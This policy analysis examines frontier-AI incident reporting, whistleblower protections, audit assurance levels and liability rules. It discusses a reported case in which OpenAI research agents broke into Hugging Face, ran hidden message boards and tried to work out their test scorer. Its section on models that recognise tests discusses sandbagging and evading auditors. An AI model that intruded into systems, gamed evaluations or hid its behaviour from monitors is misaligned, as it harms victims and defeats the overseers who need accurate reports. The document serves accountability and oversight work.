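The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California gives a company 15 days from discovering the incident, according to the text of SB 53 on the legal database CounselStack. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), which described the law at its signing. A company could therefore investigate for weeks before the 72 hours begin. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so managers can't delay the report by putting off the conclusion.

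If the July break-in had qualified as a reportable incident, and the reporting period had begun when OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July, a report would have been due in Illinois by 23 July and in California by 4 August. When an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both also accept reports from the public, so a victim like Hugging Face could presumably report an incident without waiting for the developer.

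California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report it receives from a company. It may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the section on incidents gives it no power to make the company fix anything. New York gave its new office more authority. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can write rules, so it could respond to a pattern of incidents without waiting for legislators.

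California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so residents can't use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one in July. They will get a yearly summary instead, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. The summary must be anonymous, which will be difficult because there are so few frontier companies that any interesting detail may reveal which one was involved. The state might leave such details out as a result.

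### Employees who speak up

A company's managers may not know about a problem or may not want to report it, and employees are often the only people outside management who have the information. The Illinois law protects some employees who come forward. An earlier text of the bill, from the Illinois General Assembly, bars developers from punishing covered employees for going to the state, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. It also bars developers from using contracts to stop those employees from doing so.

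The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The second ground is probably easier to show. An engineer who sees a few agents posting on a strange message board would struggle to show that 50 people might die, but may well be able to show that the company is ignoring its own safety plan.

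Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and give those who do a monthly update on the company's response. Officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter, except those accused in a report. A process like this could have helped at OpenAI, where news of the agents' message boards was slow to reach the leaders who could act on it. But a quarterly summary could have arrived too late, and the law can't ensure that anyone recognises a warning sign.

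SB 53 has its own protections for employees who report AI safety violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. These protections apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's section on safety plans and public reports. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including material the company blacked out for the public. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive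 material on its premises and take no notes.

The auditor's report must explain any serious departure from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real power. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact it for them too, which seems hard to justify when those officials enforce the law.

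An Illinois auditor will be able to catch a company that promises to test every model and then skips a test, but will find much less to report at a company that promises very little and does it. The law also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the company met the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, because that deadline is in a different section.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address who is fit to be an auditor. The governor signed laws in October that create a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Illinois requires only "demonstrated competence", which the company judges when it hires an auditor. Validation could make that judgement more reliable, but it doesn't by itself require a developer to hire an auditor.

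### What a full audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with 48 authors, describes audits that go well beyond checking compliance. Some of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they may benefit if audits become more common. According to the paper, its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

The paper proposes that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with the law, industry standards and the company's own policies. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems (including loss of control), theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

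The auditor looks at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A secret training run needs chips, so a company that can't account for a large amount of its computing power may be hiding something or may not know what its own staff are doing. Decision-making matters because an auditor who knows who wrote a safety document, and what pressure they were under, can better judge whether to trust it.

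An audit of one part can be accurate and still give the wrong impression of the whole. The paper describes four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
- Each component is safe by itself, but the components are dangerous in combination.
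- The public product is secure, but the servers that hold the model's weights are not.

The July incident is an example of the first. An auditor could have given OpenAI's public products a clean report that month while an unreleased research model was attacking another company.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They range from the lowest, where the auditor mostly believes what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

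| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks. Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | A three-week test found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden training runs; abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
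| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to models' inner workings; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company ran no secret training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
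| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. It says AAL-1 is achievable now and lists METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two highest levels were not feasible when the paper appeared. It suggested that if significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 draws on how arms control treaties are verified, and the paper says the US and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with safety standards.

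If an auditor had been working at OpenAI in June, an AAL-1 audit of a released model would almost certainly have missed the message boards, because the agents on them were running in an internal experiment. With some luck, an AAL-2 auditor might have found a board in a sample of logs or heard about one from staff. An AAL-3 auditor would have had access to the alert of 27 June and the authority to ask about it, but might not have understood it any better than OpenAI's staff did.

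The Illinois audit doesn't fit well on this scale. The auditor examines documents and internal controls closely, as in AAL-2, but nothing in the law clearly requires testing a model, which even AAL-1 involves. The penalties also look small beside these costs. Under the earlier text of the bill, a company that fails to have an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so the first fine might be no more than the cost of a thorough audit. Bad publicity would probably deter a company more than the fine.

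### The White House Accord

Six companies accepted audits voluntarily when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring describe a one-page document with four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems.
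2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the internal team and the auditor and receives their reports.

According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the committee is also supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems described in the reports. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

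On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. The companies agreed to a deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team, hiring the outside auditor and announcing how they will put the internal controls in place, CNA (2026) reports. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

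These dates fall in an awkward order. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the controls, so the auditor may start work without a settled standard. The board committee may review compliance on or before the day the standards are due. At its first meeting, the committee will probably have to consider whether the company has set up the right teams, because it will be too early to know how well the controls work.

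The Accord's scope is wider than an AAL-1 audit of a single product. It covers training as well as deployment, so the auditor should at least ask about models that the company hasn't released. The depth of the audits is much harder to judge, because none of the four layers sets a minimum amount of access or time. If a company hires an auditor at the end of December and wants findings for a January board meeting, the auditor has about a month, which is enough for AAL-1 but not for AAL-2. Later audits could go deeper if the companies choose. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-2 for the most advanced developers, which include several of the signatories.

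The auditor's findings go to the board, which can order changes immediately. No state office can do that under the three disclosure laws. But directors also have to think about revenue and competitors, and the four layers give neither the public nor the government a right to read the findings. The Accord would be much stronger if the companies published a summary of each audit with its level of assurance, as the paper recommends. They could do this without any new law.

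### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI made a separate promise in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who is there every week can see how decisions change under pressure and ask about a strange alert on the day it appears. In principle, this is close to the continuous engagement of AAL-3.

How much assurance embedded evaluators provide depends on what they may see and whom they may tell. AAL-3 requires full access to models, authority to examine any part of the company and payment from a source other than the company. An evaluator who works in the company's offices with none of these would provide far less assurance than the word "embedded" suggests. People who share an office for months also tend to become friends. Financial auditing deals with this partly through cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving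 between an auditor and a company it has audited.

As of early December, it is unclear how far either company has carried out its promise. The milestones CNA reported from the 3 December meeting include an outside auditor but no embedded evaluators. The best public example of outsiders working inside a frontier developer is still METR's brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which began only after the damage was done. The investigators worried about discouraging future invitations, and an embedded evaluator would face the same worry every day if access depended on the company's goodwill.

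### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer picks and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. These rules are sensible, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

*Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, rules on auditors' independence often treat a client as a potential problem once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. Frontier AI may have too few companies for auditors to stay below that threshold. If an auditing firm worked only for the six signatories of the Accord and earned the same from each, every client would provide about 17 percent of its revenue, so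 the firm would need other customers as well.

The paper calls for the industry to move towards payment models that avoid this dependence, ideally with progress by the end of 2026. The state could collect the money and assign the auditor. Illinois already has a way to collect it, because its law makes large developers share the cost of administering the act. New York will charge developers a similar fee, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If the state assigned the auditor, a company would have no say in the choice, and could reasonably ask for a way to object to someone who was incompetent or had ties to a competitor.

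Strict rules on independence could also leave too few auditors. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies and still own shares in them. The paper would ban lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let specialists who disclose their shares help with narrow technical questions. This compromise should become less necessary as more people learn the work.

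### Missing standards and narrow access

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards fill many volumes for financial accounts, but *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to audit against. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same company and disagree, with no agreed way to decide who is right. Without a common standard, an auditor is likely to use the company's own safety plan instead.

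Parts of a standard exist. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, for example, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results. The paper also proposes an official body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation for careless work, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further and license the assessors.

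A company can also control how much access auditors get. In late 2025, most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read the answers, as any customer can. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and some companies didn't name their evaluators. The paper recommends standard contracts, so that a company can't choose an auditor who will accept less access. It also recommends that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Companies would then have less incentive to withhold logs, because a refusal would count against them.

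Companies have good reasons to protect some information. A stolen copy of a model's weights could do more harm than a weak audit. Having auditors work in secure rooms on locked-down computers can solve much of this problem, and companies already use similar arrangements to show confidential records to potential buyers. Restrictions on notes and copies are also reasonable, as long as auditors can keep enough evidence for someone else to check their conclusions later.

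Even a good audit goes out of date, because developers change their systems far more often than the yearly audits in Illinois. The paper suggests attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version and connected tools, and suspending the finding when one of them changes. This would work well for a public product but would be harder for internal research, where the models and tools may change every day.

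### Models that recognise a test

Auditors who test a model have to assume that it behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test might behave better than usual. It might also deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Either way, the auditor would truthfully report behaviour that doesn't continue after the test.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had certainly detected that they were in a test, since they were trying to work out how its scorer worked. Apollo Research reported that standard tests failed to identify models trained to misbehave. Those models may also have detected that they were being tested, or the tests may simply have been poor. An auditor who relied on those tests would have missed the problem in either case.

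*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors keep their questions secret and that companies promise not to look at them or train on them. It also suggests hiding marker data among the questions, to help auditors detect later whether a model has trained on them, and making tests as close to real work as possible. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors can look inside the model for signs of sandbagging instead of relying only on its answers. This may help, but methods for reading a model's inner workings are still developing, and an auditor who finds no sign of deception can't be sure there was none.

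Continuous monitoring avoids part of the problem because it records what a model does in ordinary work. A model that acts as if it is always monitored could still hide its behaviour, but it would have to do so across millions of tasks, whereas an AAL-1 audit may last only three weeks.

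## Liability and insurance

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, compensates victims and gives companies a reason to spend money on safety before harm occurs. A thorough audit might cost a developer a few million dollars a year, but an agent that shut down a hospital or a bank could cost it far more if the law made the developer pay. Liability also doesn't require officials to work out which safeguards a company needs, which is an advantage when its systems change so often.

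How strong that reason is depends on what a victim has to prove, whether anybody sues, and how much money the company has.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Most American accident claims rest on negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused the harm. A claim against a frontier developer would depend on what its staff knew and which precautions were reasonable, and a court would have little settled practice to compare the developer's precautions with.

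Product liability concerns the condition of the product more than the conduct of the company. In a claim about bad design, many American courts expect the victim to show that a safer, practical design was available. For an AI agent, that might mean hiring experts to show that different training or tighter permissions would have prevented the harm. The design can also change after the sale. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a chatbot that is safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data.

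Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this standard to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everyone takes reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category.

| Standard | What the victim must prove | Does a careful developer pay? |
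|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty of care, careless conduct, causation and harm | No |
| Product liability for bad design | A defect, often through a safer alternative design; causation and harm | Sometimes, if the product was defective anyway |
| Strict liability | That the company's activity caused the harm | Yes |

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its reasoning also applies to misuse, because a small criminal group that causes a disaster has far too little money to pay the victims, whereas the developer may have some and could have made the attack harder.

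### How much safety liability can buy

A simple model shows when the threat of paying is enough. Suppose a safeguard reduces the probability of a disaster. Two formulas give the value of that reduction:

society's gain = cut in probability × H

developer's gain = cut in probability × q × the smaller of H and A

H is the harm the disaster would cause, A is the most the developer could pay from its assets and insurance, and q is the chance that the developer would have to pay if the disaster happened.

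Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is $100 billion, A is $20 billion, q is one half, and the safeguard cuts the probability of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

- Society gains 0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million.
- The developer gains 0.005 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $50 million.

If the safeguard costs $200 million, it is well worth buying for society, but the developer would lose $150 million by buying it. The developer might still buy it to protect its reputation or because its staff care about safety, but liability alone would not give it enough reason to.

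Making lawsuits easier to win would not solve the problem in this example. Even if q rose to one, the developer would gain only $100 million. If q stayed at one half, the developer would need more than $80 billion in assets and insurance for the safeguard to be worth its price. For a disaster this large, the company's ability to pay therefore limits the incentive more than the rules of proof do. For an ordinary break-in that costs the victim $5 million, the incentive depends almost entirely on q rather than A.

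The formula describes strict liability, under which the developer still pays if the disaster happens despite the safeguard. Under negligence, if a court would consider a developer with the safeguard careful, buying it removes the whole expected bill of 0.01 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $100 million. This incentive is still too small, but it is twice what strict liability gives at the same q.

Negligence has a different weakness. Once the developer has bought the safeguard, it owes nothing for the remaining 0.5 percent chance of disaster, which represents $500 million in expected harm, so it can ignore that harm when deciding whether to train the model. Strict liability makes the developer count at least part of it, which is probably the best argument for that standard. But developers don't collect all the benefits of their models, so charging them for all the harm could stop some models that would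 do more good than harm. Strict liability could also encourage companies to move dangerous work into subsidiaries with few assets.

The model assumes the developer knows the probabilities, but nobody does. A company that sincerely believes the chance of disaster is one in a million will see little reason to buy the safeguard, whatever the law makes it pay.

### When an agent breaks in without instructions

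Suppose the retailer asks its coding assistant to fix a fault in delivery tracking, and the assistant, without being told to, breaks into a courier company's server to get the data it needs. The question is how existing law might handle the courier's claim for compensation.

The courier can't sue the assistant because it is not a legal person. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists four parties that might be liable instead: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that turned it into a product, the business that deployed it, and the employee who set it to work.

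Duty is the first difficulty in a negligence claim. People generally owe a duty of care to strangers whom they foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, but American courts are more reluctant to recognise one when the loss is purely financial. If the courier loses only staff time and business in the break-in, the developer could argue that it owed the courier no duty.

The courier also has to prove causation. Another person's deliberate crime can break the chain between someone's carelessness and the harm, and a developer might argue that the agent's own decision did the same. California has barred that argument since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that, under Civil Code section 1714.46, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a case by saying that it "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant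 can still dispute causation in other ways, for example by showing that the retailer removed a safeguard.

Courts elsewhere may reach a similar result. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

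Some scholars would go further and treat an AI agent like an employee, whose employer pays for wrongs committed at work. But an employer is liable in this way only if the employee committed a legal wrong. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an AI agent can't commit one unless the law first gives it duties it can breach.

Foreseeability is becoming easier to prove. Before 2026, a developer could plausibly say that nobody expected a coding assistant to hack a stranger, but that would be much harder to believe after the Hugging Face break-in and several similar incidents. A developer's own safety tests could also show that it knew of the danger. As with capability thresholds, this legal risk could discourage testing, unless courts also treat a failure to test as careless.

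Hacking laws are a poor fit because they generally depend on intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue, but it covers intentional access, and the retailer didn't know what its assistant was doing. An agent's written reasoning may show that it recognised a limit and ignored it, but a court that treats the agent as a tool can't easily attribute that knowledge to the company. British law may have a similar gap. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, questions whether the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 reaches a company that was only careless or reckless in releasing a harmful system.

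### Dividing the bill

If the courier wins, someone has to decide how much the retailer and the developer each pay. The retailer chose the task and gave the assistant its permissions, while the developer trained the model and knew most about its tendencies. A sensible division would depend on what each company controlled. The retailer would pay more if it had given the assistant passwords it did not need, and the developer would pay more if the assistant had evaded a well-designed limit.

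Contracts may override that division. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The courier never signed those terms, so they don't prevent it from suing the provider. But as between the provider and the retailer, such terms can leave the loss with the retailer, which knows far less about the model.

Two proposals in Congress would limit such terms. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and make a developer's unreasonable limits on its own liability unenforceable. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a business deploying an AI system could be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system. Otherwise, the business could usually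 ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach. Under this rule, the retailer would probably avoid liability even if it had given the assistant far too much access.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, would instead apply joint and several liability when both companies contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The courier could then collect the full amount from either company. This protects victims when one company has no money, but it can leave the other paying for that company's mistakes.

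### Court cases so far

Courts have begun to treat AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. As of December 2025, no court had yet found liability in the chatbot cases, according to Drug and Device Law Blog (2025). In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that a company selling AI hiring software acted as the employer's agent and could itself be liable for discrimination.

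AI developers probably can't rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) describes a general view that the law does not protect companies whose own models generate the content.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why q may be low even when everybody knows who did the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Hugging Face then indicated that it would not go to court. A victim may have good reasons not to sue, such as legal costs or the hope of working with the other company later, but its decision removes much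 of the deterrent.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer crime law. LASST does not know of any AI agent having hacked it, so it relies on the state's unfair competition law for the right to sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The computer crime law requires that a defendant acted "knowingly", so LASST may have to show more than that AI agents accessed the systems without permission.

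California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested a dangerous product without adequate safeguards and misled the public, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Both claims could be true, since each company should have foreseen a danger common to the whole industry.

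Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, in a *Complaint* (2026) dated 1 June. According to Dickinson Wright, Florida also wants a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If a judge granted the order, it would have much of the effect of a licensing law, but without legislators debating the rules or experts writing a standard.

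State lawsuits matter for deterrence because an attorney general can sue when the victim prefers not to. They are also partly political, since attorneys general choose which companies to sue.

### The turn to liability in Washington

The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to regulation. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents "immediately" and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Baker Botts reports that the task force is considering whether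 and how existing liability laws can apply to AI companies.

This approach is appealing because the laws already exist and apply to any harmful system, whatever it cost to train. But most accident law is state law, and private victims enforce it. A federal official can't order a state court to find a company negligent, and a warning from a task force doesn't create a reporting deadline by itself. Eastland also reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Courts could eventually answer many of the open questions, but their first important decisions may concern models that companies have long since replaced.

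Hawley called for new liability rules at a Senate hearing on 30 September, arguing that AI agents are products and that their makers should pay if reckless design leads to serious harm. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes a plan that would also cover users who deploy agents recklessly. Grande's (2026) *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties supported civil and criminal liability for makers and users. Other Republicans at the hearing were more concerned about falling behind China.

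Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A federal recklessness claim would give victims another option if Congress added it to existing state law, but would leave many of them worse off if it replaced that law.

The following day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make operators liable under federal hacking law for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. Developers would be liable, civilly and criminally, if they knew or had reason to know that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

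The developer's standard largely avoids the problem of intent. A company that tests its model's hacking skills knows about them, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The operator's standard is harder to apply, because a court would have to decide what it means for software to be reckless. The criminal penalties could also reach people whom a damages award would not affect. Murphy said that the bill would make the heads of AI companies develop responsibly or face prison, a threat that doesn't depend on how much money the company has.

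On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes the aim as helping people harmed by AI to sue for damages. In the model, the draft would raise q. That could substantially help a company like the courier, which has no contract with the developer and no say in how the agent is set up. It would help much less with a disaster that costs more than the developer owns.

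### The new European rules

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless.

The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. This could matter a great deal for AI, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

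However, only individuals can claim. The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not property that people use only for work, data that they use for work, or purely financial losses. The courier would therefore have no claim, and neither would Hugging Face. The Directive would probably not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research either, since the developer never put the model on the market. The Directive suits a faulty home robot or a harmful health app much better than an agent that hacks a company.

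### Insurance, and what insurers leave out

Insurance can make liability more effective by increasing the amount that victims can collect and giving a second company a reason to care about safety. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can inspect a developer's controls, charge more if they are weak, or refuse to cover the developer.

Insurance improves safety only if its price reflects the risk, so the second effect disappears if every developer pays the same premium. In the example above, suppose that half of the developer's $20 billion came from insurance at a flat price. The safeguard would then save the developer only 0.005 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $25 million, because the insurer would get the rest of the benefit.

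Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, but they have no comparable records for AI agents. They also worry about many customers making claims at once, since thousands of businesses may rely on the same model and one fault could affect them all.

Some insurers are responding by excluding AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written a still wider exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Not all policies have these exclusions, and specialist insurers sell AI policies. But a retailer may not discover until after a break-in that its ordinary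 policy doesn't cover its coding assistant.

Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they do for cars. In the example, the developer would need more than $60 billion in cover, on top of its existing $20 billion, for the $200 million safeguard to be worth buying. Nuclear power suggests what is realistic. American operators must insure each site for about $500 million, and after a larger accident they all contribute to a shared pool. Together, the insurance and the pool provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits operators' liability to about that amount. A similar pool for frontier developers would help after a medium-sized disaster and would give each company a reason to watch its competitors' safety. It could also shut out smaller developers that can't afford to join.

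### Punitive damages and safe harbours

Courts could also make companies pay for taking risks that happened not to end in disaster. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a much larger one whose damages it could never have paid.

Suppose a careless way of training creates a 1 percent chance of the $100 billion disaster and a 10 percent chance of a small accident that costs $10 million. The developer could pay only $20 billion after the disaster, leaving $80 billion unpaid. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, the expected unpaid amount is $800 million. Since the small accident has a 10 percent chance of happening, a court would have to add $8 billion to the damages for it to make the developer bear that $800 million on average.

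The idea is clever because it collects the money while the company and the courts still exist. But the award in this example would be 800 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages above nine times the loss will rarely be constitutional. States also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislators could try to solve these problems with a new statute, but a court would still need a credible estimate of a disaster that has never happened.

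Safe harbours reduce liability for companies that meet a safety standard. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes immunity from lawsuits as a reward for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This would give developers legal certainty and put safeguards for the public in place before anyone got hurt.

The reward's appeal depends on how much liability the company would face without it. In the example, the developer's expected liability is only $100 million, so it wouldn't spend $200 million on the safeguard even for complete immunity. Once it has immunity, it also has little financial reason to do more than the standard requires. Audit standards for frontier AI are still incomplete, so a better version might presume that an audited company took reasonable care and let victims challenge that presumption with evidence.

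Haykel also considers no-fault funds, which pay victims quickly without establishing who was to blame. These would help someone who can't tell whether the developer or the deployer caused a loss. If companies pay for the fund, their contributions would have to rise with the danger of their systems, or careful companies would help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

### Harm that money cannot repair

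Critics of liability point out that no payment can make up for a catastrophe that kills people, and that a developer worth $20 billion would go bankrupt before it had paid for a $100 billion disaster. After extinction or a permanent loss of control, there would be no court to award damages and possibly no one to receive them.

Supporters can reply that liability is meant to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. The threat of paying influences decisions before harm happens, and a company that fears bankruptcy may take great care to avoid it. Precautions that prevent a costly break-in, such as tighter permissions and faster responses to alarms, could also prevent more serious harm.

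This is a good reply for accidents that a company could survive, and for precautions that guard against both those accidents and larger disasters. It works less well as the harm grows, because bankruptcy costs the owners the same whether the damage is $30 billion or $3 trillion. In the worst case, q is zero, so the developer's gain in the model is also zero, however large H is. Liability therefore gives a company no financial reason to buy a safeguard that would help only against a permanent loss of control, and a government that wants that safeguard would have to require it directly.

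## Oversight bodies: what powers they have and how fast they can act

A government that requires a safeguard needs officials who can check whether companies have it and act if they don't. Five bodies now watch frontier developers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The United States has a testing centre in the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The UK has the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department.

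Their legal powers over a frontier developer differ enormously:

| Body | Demand information | Test a model | Order a change | Stop a release | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
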